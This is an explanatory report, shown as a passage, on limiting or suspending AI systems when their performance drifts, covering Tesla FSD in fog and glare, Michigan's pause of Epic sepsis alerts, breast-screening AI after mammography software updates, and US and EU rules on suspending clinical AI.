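| Driver starts to brake | 0.5 s | 165 m |

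The Tesla travels 165 metres before anybody brakes. Braking at 5 m/s² takes another 90 metres, so the car needs 255 metres to stop. If a stationary car is hidden in the fog 200 metres from the starting point, the Tesla hits it at about 84 km/h, even though the system detected the fog, warned the driver and handed over control as designed.

The car travels 15 metres with nobody in control between disengagement and the driver's response. A system could avoid this gap by continuing to steer and brake until it detects that the driver has taken over.

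Recognising the fog one second sooner would give the driver 30 metres more for braking and reduce the impact speed to about 57 km/h. Slowing the car from the moment of the alert would help even more. If the car braked at a moderate 3 m/s² until the driver took over, and the driver then braked as before, the impact speed would drop to about 28 km/h. But a driver following in the same fog may not expect the car ahead to slow down. NHTSA also asked Tesla for details of any braking or steering at or before disengagement.

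The 2.5 seconds between alert and braking applies to a fairly attentive driver. Someone looking at a phone must first look up, work out what is wrong and find the pedals. In an earlier analysis of Autopilot crashes, NHTSA counted 211 in which the front of a Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle in its path. The agency said that in this type of crash, an inattentive driver meets a situation Autopilot can't handle. Topka (2025), who directs NHTSA's defects office, warned Tesla that a new function might encourage drowsy drivers to use FSD, although they may be unable to supervise it.

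A driver can also receive the warning in time and choose to continue. In an account on Electrek, one FSD user describes usually getting a bad-weather alert in fog and letting FSD carry on if the conditions seemed easy for a human. How easy the conditions seem for a human is a poor test of whether the software can handle them.

NHTSA's investigation includes crashes in which FSD disengaged shortly before impact. Its 2026 definition covers any crash in poor visibility if FSD was engaged at any point in the preceding 15 seconds. A car at 30 m/s travels 450 metres in that time.

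### A monitor that shares the camera's weakness

In a camera-only car, FSD uses the same images to find other vehicles and to judge whether visibility is good enough. Glare or fog can therefore impair both the driving and the visibility check at the same time.

Suppose the cameras fail to detect a stopped car in 1% of foggy encounters, and the visibility monitor fails to detect the fog in 5% of them. If the failures were independent, both would occur in one of every 2,000 encounters. But if the monitor misses the fog in half of the encounters where the cameras miss the car, both fail in one of every 200, ten times as often. The monitor's overall miss rate can still be 5%, so a test that reports only this average would not reveal the problem.

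Sharing a sensor doesn't always make failures coincide in this way. Very thick fog hides cars but is easy to recognise because it turns the whole picture grey. The runway monitor described earlier used only camera images and flagged nearly all of those taken in thick fog.

The dangerous cases are those where the picture looks normal. In thin or patchy fog, the lane markings just ahead may be sharp while a car 150 metres away has faded into the background. Bright sun can also hide one part of the scene and leave the rest clear.

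The further crashes NHTSA examined fit this explanation, since the system warned drivers late or not at all and also failed to detect or track the vehicle ahead. But investigators mostly see drives that ended in a crash, so they can't tell from their files how often the monitor detected fog in time and the driver took over without incident.

One way to catch such cases is to compare the scene with a detailed map, as Sun's monitor does. A car without such a map could instead measure how far ahead it can follow the lane markings, although worn paint will cause false alarms.

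The human driver is a second observer, but not a fully independent one, because fog and low sun impair human eyes too. People have the advantage of usually knowing when they can't see well, if they are looking at the road.

### Possible remedies

According to NHTSA, Tesla said on an April 2025 earnings call that its "direct photon-counting" removes the degradation that glare causes. The name suggests that the software uses raw light readings instead of a processed picture, which could recover detail that processing discards. It can't recover detail where glare has saturated the sensor, and fog scatters light before it reaches the camera. NHTSA has asked for test results and for the hardware and software versions that have the feature.

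A second type of sensor is most useful when the conditions that impair it differ from those that impair the camera. Radar works far better than a camera in fog and dust, and low sun doesn't blind it. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* argues that radar would have detected obstacles that cameras could not see. Other developers typically combine cameras with radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, according to Automotive Dive. Lidar provides its own light, so it works well in darkness, but fog and dust scatter laser light too.

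Radar can confuse a stopped car with a sign or a bridge, so a car that brakes for every such echo will often brake for nothing. Using radar only to check the cameras demands less of it. When radar repeatedly indicates a moving vehicle ahead that the cameras do not show, the car can warn the driver without determining which sensor is right. Cars built without radar would need new hardware, but a software update might be enough for some older Teslas that have radar units the company switched off.

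One of the papers Tesla gave NHTSA is titled "Radar Saves Us". The agency considers it relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of a camera-only system and has asked for all related messages and test records. The paper's contents are not public, and the title alone doesn't show that Tesla's engineers thought radar would have prevented these crashes.

Data from outside the car does not depend on its cameras, but its value differs for sun glare, fog and dust, the three conditions in the investigation. Software can use the time, the car's position and the direction of the road to calculate when the car will face a low sun, and then needs only a report of cloud cover to judge whether glare is likely. Weather stations can miss a bank of fog in a valley, just as the flood alerts that Waymo monitors can miss a local flood. Forecasts do not cover dust from a passing lorry or a dry field.

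Outside data would be more useful for adjusting the car's own monitor. When nearby stations report fog, the system could warn on weaker camera evidence, then return to the ordinary cutoff on a clear day. The driver would get earlier warnings when fog is likely, without more false alarms at other times.

The car could slow down until it can stop within the distance it can see, as in the stopping rule described earlier, instead of deciding whether visibility is good or bad. Slowing down also makes a later handover safer. At 15 m/s, with the same delays as in the table, the car needs 105 metres to stop instead of 255.

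In a camera-only car, however, the impaired cameras also have to measure the sight distance. A cautious design would count as visible only the stretch of road where the cameras have identified lane markings or other fixed objects, so that the car slows down when it lacks such evidence. On an unmarked rural road, the car would then drive very slowly even in clear weather, and many drivers would switch FSD off.

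## Sepsis alerts switched off during COVID-19

In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off the alerts from an AI system that predicts sepsis, because nurses had reported getting too many. In sepsis, a severe reaction to an infection causes the patient's organs to start failing. One in three patients who die in a US hospital has it, and early treatment saves lives. But staff who get many false alarms start to dismiss true ones too, a problem hospitals call *alert fatigue*.

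### How a score becomes an alert

The alerts came from the Epic Sepsis Model, which Epic Systems sells with its electronic patient record software. Epic developed the model using data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

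The model is a logistic regression that weights each item in a patient's record, such as a vital sign, a laboratory result or an order for antibiotics, adds up the weighted items and converts the total into a score from 0 to 100. The software recalculates the score every 15 minutes. When the score reaches a threshold, the software alerts the patient's care staff, who at Michigan included ward nurses. They can examine the patient and, if they suspect sepsis, start tests and treatment.

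Each hospital chooses its own threshold. A lower threshold misses fewer patients but generates more alerts (MedCity News, 2021). Epic suggests a score between 5 and 8, and Michigan's hospital operations committee chose 6, according to *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024).

### The nurses' reports and the committee's decision

Michigan paused the alerts three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient. Karandeep Singh, who headed the hospital's committee on clinical AI, said in the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that nurses had reported alerts "at levels that felt untenable".

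In a letter to a medical journal, *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy et al., 2021), Singh and seven co-authors attributed the false alerts to *dataset shift*, a change from the data used to build a model. They wrote that the pandemic had "fundamentally altered the relationship between fevers and bacterial sepsis", which led the committee to take the model out of use. A fever in a hospital patient had often pointed to a bacterial infection, but COVID-19, a viral disease that antibiotics don't treat, also causes fever. The letter gives no accuracy figures to support this explanation.

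The restriction removed the alerts, and staff relied on their own observation of patients instead. The model evidently kept calculating scores, because Kamran and colleagues later analysed scores from Michigan for adult hospital stays up to December 2020.

The letter says the committee "decommissioned" the model, but the alerts later returned. By late 2021 Singh was describing a threshold of 6 as current practice on Michigan's wards. The published accounts don't give the date of the return or the condition for it.

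Staff complaints are a useful trigger because they don't depend on anyone establishing which patients had sepsis, and they show whether the people receiving the alerts can keep up, which accuracy statistics leave out. But they detect only one kind of error. If the pandemic had pushed scores down, there would have been fewer alerts, and nurses would have had no reason to complain about the missing ones.

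Finlayson and colleagues ask clinicians to report any mismatch between a model's predictions and their own judgement. These reports could reveal some of these misses. They also want hospital committees to make reporting easy and to tell the person who raised a concern how it was resolved.

### Alert counts at 24 hospitals

The nurses' impression matched a broader pattern. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) collected scores from four health systems in Michigan, New York, Massachusetts and Missouri between 3 November 2019 and 25 April 2020. They aligned the hospitals by the date of the first COVID-19 case, applied a threshold of 6 at every hospital and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

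| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| One week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| Two weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Five weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

From three weeks before the first case to three weeks after it, the number of patients fell by 35% while total alerts rose by 43%. The share of patients setting off an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

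Part of that rise occurred because hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so many of their healthier patients were gone. If they had lost only patients who never set off alerts, the same 953 alerts would have come from 6,634 people, and the share would have risen to 14%. The drop in patients doesn't explain the other 410 alerts a day. Most of them appeared in the third week after the first case, when patient numbers barely changed but alerts rose by 31%.

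The share of patients with an alert was an earlier warning sign than the total. It stayed at 9% or 10% for the eight weeks before the first case and reached 15% a week before the total jumped. A hospital tracking this share could have started investigating before its nurses were overwhelmed.

Averaged over the 24 hospitals, alerts rose from about 40 a day to 57. The share of patients with an alert generally rose at the larger hospitals and varied more at the smaller ones. Checking a COVID-19 patient also meant putting on protective clothing, so each alert could take longer to answer.

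### A drifted model or sicker patients

According to the letter, the model had drifted and many of the new alerts were false. Wong and colleagues, who also included Singh, allowed that the remaining patients may really have been sicker. More than a quarter of the patients hospitalised with COVID-19 in the first wave needed to be transferred to intensive care or died. A model that responds to signs of serious illness should give such patients higher scores. The study counted alerts without checking their accuracy, so it can't show which explanation is right.

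The way to separate them is to compare patients who had the same score before and during the pandemic. Let *s* be the score. The quantity to check is

P(bacterial sepsis | score = s)

If the patients were simply sicker, more people would have a score of 10 in April than in January, but each would be as likely as before to have sepsis. If the model had drifted, a patient with a score of 10 would be less likely to have sepsis than before.

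This comparison requires every patient's score, COVID-19 test result and eventual diagnosis, including for patients who set off no alert. The diagnosis is the hardest of these to establish. Researchers usually identify sepsis automatically from signs of organ failure plus orders for cultures and antibiotics. A patient with failing lungs from COVID-19 who received antibiotics as a precaution could meet that definition without having a bacterial infection. Doctors would therefore have to review a sample of records by hand, ideally without seeing the scores.

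Kamran and colleagues later studied more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals between January 2020 and June 2022. They found that the model distinguished patients with sepsis from those without it about equally well whether or not they had COVID-19, despite a large difference in alerts between the two groups. This counts against the idea that COVID-19 made the scores meaningless, but the scores could still have drifted. If COVID-19 added five points to every infected patient's score, those patients would keep the same order and this test would show no change, but someone who would have scored 2 would now set off an alert.

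The same nine-hospital study found that the model performed worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses (Malcom, *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*). The researchers suggested that sepsis is harder to tell apart from other problems in very sick patients. Both explanations may therefore be right, because sicker patients can themselves make the model less accurate.

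Pausing the alerts to relieve overloaded nurses makes sense under either explanation, but the next step depends on the cause. If the model had drifted, the hospital should recalibrate it or use it on a narrower group of patients. If the alerts were accurate, the hospital should find more people to answer them and turn the alerts back on quickly. Wong and colleagues caution that hospitals designed their responses to sepsis alerts around bacterial infections, so even accurate alerts may prompt care that doesn't suit COVID-19.

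### What Michigan gave up

Michigan researchers' pre-pandemic data allow a rough estimate of the loss from switching off the alerts. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covered 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, 2,552 of them involving sepsis. The model's *area under the curve* was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported. This measure is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

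In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh attributed the gap between claimed and measured accuracy mainly to how Epic had defined sepsis. Epic used billing codes and dated onset to when a clinician intervened. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies and arrived at 0.65, so the poor result was not specific to Michigan.

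At a threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 hospital stays. It missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis. Alerts are most useful for patients whom staff would otherwise treat late, and the model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

That is about four patients a week over the 45 weeks of the study. Staff would have had to check about 153 flagged patients a week to find them, or 38 for each one who might have benefited. If cases fell in proportion to patient numbers across the 24 hospitals, between two and three patients a week who might have benefited went without an alert during the pause. The figure for the whole hospital could be higher, because the validation left out stays in which staff could have received live alerts. But some of the alerts would have come too late or been ignored.

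Kamran and colleagues' findings suggest the loss was even smaller. In 77,582 stays at Michigan, the area under the curve fell to 0.47 when they used only scores from before doctors had ordered any test or treatment that suggested sepsis. The model uses antibiotic orders as an input, so part of its apparent accuracy came from doctors' own suspicions. At this early stage, 5% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, compared with 4.9% of all patients, so nurses would have found about as many cases by checking the same number of patients at random.

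However, MetroHealth, a health system in Cleveland, reported that emergency patients received antibiotics sooner and spent more days alive and out of hospital when staff could see the model's warnings. A mediocre prediction can help if it prompts a busy team to check a patient again. But the study took place in an emergency department, where many patients have just arrived, so its result may not apply to Michigan's wards.

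### Narrower restrictions Michigan could have tried

Raising the threshold would have been the quickest change. Moving it from 6 to 8 would have stayed within Epic's suggested range and removed the lowest-scoring alerts. But the model already missed two-thirds of sepsis cases at 6, and it would have missed more at a higher threshold, including among patients without COVID-19, for whom nothing had changed. To choose a new value, the committee needed to know how many alerts and true cases there were at each score in April 2020. It could have counted the alerts within a day, but counting the true cases required diagnoses that were not yet available.

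The hospital could also have switched off the alerts only on wards that treated COVID-19. To do this, it would have had to count alerts by ward, which is easy, and reliably keep COVID-19 patients separate from other patients. If a ward changed from surgery to COVID-19 care overnight, the hospital would have had to change that ward's alert setting the same day.

Excluding individual patients with COVID-19 would have matched the suspected cause most closely. But this depended on test results, and in spring 2020 tests were scarce and often slow, so feverish patients would have kept setting off alerts while they waited. Patients with COVID-19 can also develop bacterial sepsis, and excluding them would have removed whatever protection the alerts gave, although those in intensive care were already closely observed.

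Michigan could instead have kept every alert but sent it to other staff. At the health system WellSpan, remote nurses assess sepsis alerts before contacting the bedside team, according to the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. Hospital deaths fell after the change, though other causes may have contributed, and the arrangement was especially useful during pandemic staff shortages. To do the same, Michigan would have needed experienced nurses to spare and a way to reroute the alerts.

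Pausing all the alerts was a reasonable first step, because the nurses needed relief at once, the alerts had shown little value, and most of the more selective options required information the hospital did not yet have. It was a weaker choice for the following weeks. The software was still calculating scores, so the committee could have tested each option on them without interrupting anyone, and restored alerts for patients without COVID-19 once test results came quickly enough.

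### Why missed sepsis is hard to count

The saved scores can show which patients would have set off an alert during a pause, but not whether a nurse would have acted on it or whether the patient would have received antibiotics sooner.

The effect is also small compared with ordinary variation. The Michigan validation recorded about 56 sepsis cases a week, and a count of that size varies by seven or eight by chance. A few late treatments a week would be hard to detect even in a normal year. In April 2020 the number of patients, their illnesses and the available staff were all changing, so a comparison with the previous month would be weak evidence about the alerts.

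The usual definition of sepsis also biases the case count, because it includes only patients for whom a doctor ordered cultures and antibiotics and misses cases that nobody recognised or treated. If alerts prompt doctors to order them, switching off the alerts can lower the recorded number of cases while more patients go untreated.

A hospital could get a better answer by switching the alerts off in a randomly chosen half of its wards and comparing deaths and treatment times with those in the other half. The comparison would need many months of data, and staff moving between wards would make any difference harder to detect.

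### The revised model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses many small decision trees instead of a single weighted sum, and hospitals can tune it on their own patients' records. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still had the original.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems, including Michigan. The new version had an area under the curve of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. It also remained much more accurate than the original before doctors showed any sign of suspecting sepsis. In the cases it caught at Michigan, its warning came a median of about seven hours before that first sign. A hospital that switched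 off this version would therefore lose considerably more than Michigan did in 2020.

Michigan had the lowest result of the four, at 0.82. When each site's threshold was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% of the patients flagged at Michigan had sepsis, compared with 26% at the best site. That threshold ranged from a score of 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a hospital that wants to reduce alerts by raising its threshold can't safely copy another hospital's threshold.

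Epic also advises hospitals using the new version to disregard scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, because those scores vary too much. This removes unreliable predictions, but at Michigan 30% of sepsis cases began before the model had produced a usable score.

In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the version without local tuning at three hospitals near Boston and obtained a less favourable result. The area under the curve was 0.86 when they took one peak score per hospital stay. It fell to 0.62 when they evaluated the predictions hour by hour, as staff would experience them, and there were 24 false alerts for every true one.

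Wong and colleagues also simulated a common remedy for alert fatigue, muting further alerts for a patient for eight hours after the first. The result dropped to 0.53, close to chance. Patients who develop sepsis often set off a false alarm early in their stay, and muting then hides the later, correct alert. They recommend muting because it greatly reduces alerts, but a hospital that adopts it should check which true warnings it loses.

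### Monitoring and suspension since the pandemic

Other hospitals besides Michigan also switched off the original model. The model sent so many alerts that doctors ignored them or hospitals turned them off, according to STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn’t predict victory* (2026).

Apart from any legal duty to suspend a tool, recent guidance recommends that hospitals decide in advance what would justify such a step. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* (2026) recommends tracking accuracy, the number of alerts and how often staff override them. If performance declines, the hospital should recalibrate, retrain, restrict or withdraw the tool, depending on the risk. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* (2026) adds clinically important missed cases to the criteria, which would cover the errors that nurses'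 complaints leave out.

*High Time for Pathology AI* (2026) proposes two limits for AI that reads tissue samples. Crossing a warning limit would start an investigation, and crossing a stop limit could suspend the tool if safety was at risk. If the equipment, software or model has changed, the department should retest the tool before switching it back on. For a sepsis model, the warning limit could be a set rise in the share of patients with an alert, and the stop limit could depend on how many alerts the nurses on duty can answer.

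*From Algorithm to Bedside* (2026) reports that most clinical AI tools in use are never systematically re-evaluated, that hospitals rarely have funding for such checks, and that regulators seldom require them.

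## Breast-screening AI after equipment changes, and the rules on limiting clinical use

A software update to X-ray machines in north-east Scotland roughly tripled the share of women whom an AI program flagged as possibly having breast cancer, although the program had not changed. A breast-screening service can limit its AI more selectively than the Michigan hospital that switched off its sepsis alerts for every patient, because each image normally carries a record of the machine and software that produced it.

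### The Scottish update

The program, Mia, reads mammograms (X-ray images of the breast). It gives each examination a score between 0 and 1 and recommends recall (asking the woman to come back for further tests) if the score reaches a threshold. In the UK, two people normally read each examination. If they disagree, one or more further readers decide (arbitration).

Researchers ran Mia on stored images from 55,916 women whom NHS Grampian had screened between April 2016 and March 2019. The results had no effect on the women's care. All five screening machines were Hologic Selenia Dimensions, a model on which nobody had evaluated Mia before. At its manufacturer's preset threshold, Mia would have flagged 47.7% of the women for recall, while NHS Grampian had actually recalled 5.0%.

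The manufacturer, Kheiron Medical Technologies, then calculated a higher threshold from local examinations. With that threshold, Mia's recall rate jumped partway through the period on four of the machines. The image records showed that each jump coincided with an update of the machine's software from version 1.7 to 1.8. Monthly recall rates ranged from 8.3% to 13.2% on the old version and from 23.8% to 38.6% on the new one. The first human reader's recall rates barely changed, and their accuracy didn't fall. The machines received the update at different times, which is strong evidence that it caused the jumps, because a change in the women attending would probably have affected all the machines at once.

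Kheiron therefore set separate thresholds, 0.27 for the old software and 0.43 for the new. On 45,444 examinations, Mia's recall rate fell from 48.3% at the preset threshold to 13.0%. Of the 303 cancers that routine screening had found, Mia flagged 277, down from 298. The change avoided 16,033 recall recommendations, about 760 for each additional cancer missed. Mia still flagged more than twice as many women as the first human reader, who recalled 5.4% and found 261 of the cancers.

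Moving the threshold can correct a shift only if the AI still ranks the images well. If an update raises every score by a similar amount, a higher threshold cancels out the increase. If the update hides details that the AI uses to recognise cancer, no threshold will restore the lost accuracy, and the manufacturer may have to retrain the model.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

The recall rate of Google's AI reader also varied with equipment. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested the reader on 115,973 past examinations from five UK services. It recalled 6.3% of women imaged on an older Hologic model and 10.9% of those imaged on the newer Selenia Dimensions. The two models imaged different women, so this comparison is weaker evidence of an equipment effect than the Scottish jumps.

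The team then ran the AI in the background at two London services in late 2023 and early 2024, using thresholds set on images about eight years old. The AI flagged 11.3% of women for recall at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. After about two weeks, the researchers raised the thresholds, aiming to bring the AI's recall rate within two percentage points of that reader's. One service just met the target, with 6.7% for the AI and 4.7% for the reader. The other missed it, with 10% and 4.7%. The AI ranked cancers above healthy cases about as well as it had on the old images, so most of the problem lay in the threshold. But newer machines were only one of several changes, and Kelly and colleagues also point to differences in the women screened and in how the human readers behaved.

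NHS Grampian used a later version of Mia in 2023. De Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026) report in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* that, during the study, the service paused hardware and software changes to its machines instead of restricting the AI. This is practical for seven months, but a permanent pause would deny the service every improvement to its X-ray equipment.

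The thresholds were out of date even with the machines frozen. Kheiron had recommended recalibrating the thresholds before the study, but time and governance constraints prevented this, so the service used thresholds from the earlier Scottish data. Mia recommended recall for 14.6% of women, up from 13.0%. de Vries and colleagues suggest the increase may have come from natural variation or from a software change before the study began, by which time the machines were on version 1.10.

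An update to the AI can change its scores too. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) used two versions of the AI reader Transpara to score 117,709 Norwegian examinations, all from one model of Siemens machine. Of the 737 cancers found at screening, the newer version gave the top risk score to 93.5% and the older version to 87.1%. The newer version was better overall, but 11 of these cancers dropped out of the top category. A service that sends only top-scoring examinations for extra review would find a slightly different set of cancers after such an update.

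*Influence of Mammography Acquisition Parameters on AI and Radiologist Interpretive Performance* (2025) examined machine version, X-ray exposure, compression force and four other settings. AuntMinnie's *Mammography acquisition parameters affect both AI, radiologist reads* reported that such settings affected radiologists as well as AI. Radiologists are therefore not a perfectly stable reference for judging the AI, and when the two start to disagree after an equipment change, the service should check both.

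### Restricting by machine and software

A service can keep a list, *V*, of the combinations on which somebody has checked the AI, and let it read an image only if

(machine model, machine software, image-processing settings, AI version) ∈ *V*

Images outside the list go to human readers. The rule suits this kind of drift because a computer can apply it to each image before the AI reads it, and because two people can still read the examination, as they did before the AI was introduced. If a field is missing, the cautious choice is to treat the image as outside the list, as with the restrictive mode for driving conditions described earlier.

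Mackenzie, Loveland and van Engen (2025), in *Survey of image processing settings used for mammography systems*, collected image records from 497 UK machines of seven models. Each model ran between two and seven software versions, for a total of 36 combinations of model and version, not counting differences in processing settings. The seven Fujifilm machines in the survey each ran a different version.

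A rule based on the software version alone would also miss some changes. The survey shows test images taken five months apart on the same machine that look different because someone had changed the processing settings. Manufacturers store these settings in different fields, and Hologic's newest version spreads them and other system settings over 145 entries. Mackenzie and colleagues warn that fields can be empty or wrong. An ageing detector may also change the images without changing any version number.

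The service therefore also needs to watch what the AI does. *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) uses a CUSUM test, a running total of how far results exceed what is normal. Suppose the AI reads 180 examinations a week from one machine and normally flags 18. Let *x* be the number it flags this week. The total *S* is updated by

S_new = max(0, S_old + x − 18 − 2)

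where the 2 is an allowance for chance, and an alarm sounds when *S* passes 20. A jump to 54 flags, as after a tripling, sets off the alarm in the first week. A small rise to 22 takes about ten weeks. With these settings a false alarm would come only once in many years on average. A second total should track falls, since a falling rate may mean missed cancers.

The cost of the restriction is mostly reading time. Imagine a service that screens 1,000 women a week on five machines, 200 on each, with one human reader and the AI as the second. The AI can't process 10% of examinations, and these get a second human reader. That makes 1,100 human reads a week before arbitration. Each machine that comes off the list adds 180 more. At one minute per read:

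| Machines off the list | Human reads a week | Added reading time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,100 | None |
| 1 | 1,280 | 3 hours |
| 3 | 1,640 | 9 hours |
| 5, or AI off everywhere | 2,000 | 15 hours |

If the hospital updates all five machines in the same week, the narrow restriction becomes a complete shutdown. The hospital could instead update one machine, check the AI on its images and then update the rest. This plan requires spare reader time. Kelly and colleagues estimate that using AI as the second reader would cut total reading time by 32%, and a service that had reduced its staff to match might not have even the three hours to spare.

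In this example, leaving the AI on would take less time than restricting it. If flags tripled on one machine, arbitration would review at most 36 more women a week, which would take about 72 minutes at two minutes each, while the restriction takes three hours. But nobody knows beforehand whether an update will push scores up or down. If scores fall, the AI will pass more cancers as normal, and a sole human reader will miss some of them. The extra reading guards against these misses for the first week or two, until the service has counted the flags and had people review a sample of the images.

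Confirming that the AI still finds cancer takes much longer. Kheiron's local calibration used 200 confirmed cancers, and setting the new threshold reliably after the Scottish update took 35 more from one machine. At 8 cancers per 1,000 women, a machine that screens 200 women a week would take about 22 weeks to reach 35 cancers and nearly two and a half years to reach 200. Ten machines with the same combination would reach 200 in about three months. Services should pool their results, and a national body could maintain the list for all of them. Until cancer detection is confirmed, the AI can score images from updated machines without anyone acting on the scores.

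### What US rules control

In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises a medical device for stated *indications for use*, which describe the condition it addresses and the patients it is for. For software that helps radiologists detect and diagnose suspicious areas, the label must also describe compatible imaging hardware and situations in which the software may fail. These limits are fixed before sale and bind the manufacturer more than the hospital, because US law generally leaves doctors free to use a lawfully marketed device outside its indications. A hospital can always be stricter than the label and does not need FDA permission to stop using the AI on one machine.

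Widening use again may need the FDA's agreement, which a manufacturer can seek in advance through a *predetermined change control plan*. The plan describes which changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will test each one and what result it must achieve. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can later make those changes without a new application. Congress wrote such plans into law in 2022, and the FDA published final guidance on them for AI devices in December 2024. A plan for a mammography AI could specify the test that new machine software must pass before the manufacturer adds it to the list of compatible equipment, so the conditions for restoring use would be agreed before any problem arose.

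The plan covers changes by the AI's manufacturer, but the Scottish problem began with an update from the maker of the X-ray machines. Unless the two companies communicate, a rise in recalls may be the first sign that something is wrong. Mackenzie and colleagues want equipment suppliers to disclose any change that affects how images look, and suggest that departments may have to stop using AI until somebody has shown that it still works.

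US rules on monitoring after a device goes into use are less developed. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, but this requirement does not cover a tripled recall rate. In September 2025 the FDA asked for public comments on how to measure AI devices' performance in everyday use, including how to detect and respond to drift, but the request did not require anyone to monitor devices.

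### The EU duty to suspend

Under Article 26 of the EU's AI Act, the *deployer* of a high-risk AI system (the organisation using it, such as a hospital) must follow the provider's instructions and monitor how the system works. If the deployer has reason to think the system may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the supplier and the authorities without undue delay.

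How this applies to a machine update depends on the instructions. If they list compatible software versions and the new one is missing, the hospital breaks the instructions by continuing to use the AI on that machine. If the new version is listed but the AI performs poorly anyway, the duty to suspend may apply. The article refers to suspending use of the system and doesn't mention partial suspension. A hospital could reasonably argue that the AI presents no such risk on machines without the update, but it would need evidence from those machines.

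None of this binds hospitals yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law of 8 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules after delays in preparing the technical standards that companies need to comply. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the rules now apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, including medical devices. They apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, such as prioritising emergency patients. The original date for most high-risk systems was 2 August 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

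Many existing systems may remain exempt even after that, because the Act's grace period generally covers high-risk systems already on the market before the relevant date, unless their design later changes significantly. New software on an X-ray machine doesn't alter the design of the AI that reads its images, so it presumably wouldn't end the exemption. The update could therefore cause drift in a system to which the legal duty doesn't apply.

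Medical devices' place in the high-risk regime could also change before 2028. The law firm Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* treated it as settled after EU negotiators reached a deal in May 2026. But the amending law lets the European Commission limit particular duties where product law protects people equally well. A separate reform of medical-device law is under way, and the European Parliament's health committee has proposed its own revisions, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. In *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026), TÜV-Verband, a German association of testing organisations, warned that the reform could take medical devices out of the AI Act.

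### Patients missing from the tests

The same logic could limit an AI reader to the kinds of patients included in its testing. Critics object that this would withhold a useful tool from people whom researchers have already neglected. Fewer of them would then appear in the records of AI use, making the evidence gap harder to close.

Limiting Mia's use could delay some cancer diagnoses. In Grampian, Mia's extra check found 11 cancers that routine reading had missed among 10,889 women, or about 1 per 1,000. If it worked equally well for an excluded group of 10,000 women, about ten of them would have their cancer diagnosed later than necessary. Some women already go without the check because Mia cannot process their images. This happened with 10.4% of examinations in the Grampian study, mostly because Mia accepts only the four standard images and some women need more.

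Proving that an AI works for a small group can take years, so a rule of "no use until proven" would exclude such groups for a very long time. Kelly and colleagues estimate that a proper test needs 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers in each group, or 10,000 to 15,000 examinations. Women of mixed ethnicity made up about 1% of their sample, with only 21 cancers. At that share, a service would have to screen 1 million to 1.5 million women to collect enough examinations from this group.

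However, performance does sometimes differ between groups. Healthcare in Europe reported that an FDA-authorised AI's false positives varied with patients' race and age. According to Health Imaging's *Age, race and density status influence AI performance on mammogram reads*, Derek Nguyen of Duke University, who worked on that study, pointed out that the FDA doesn't require diverse data for validation. Kelly and colleagues found no systematic disadvantage for any group, but their AI flagged Asian women and women in their fifties somewhat too readily, mostly at thresholds higher than those set for the screening services. More false positives mean more needless tests and worry for the group that critics of a restriction want to help.

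How much a woman loses when the AI is turned off depends on who reads her images instead. In the UK, a second person reads them, so she gets the care that was standard before the AI. In the US, one radiologist usually reads alone, so the objection to turning the AI off is much stronger there because she loses the second opinion.

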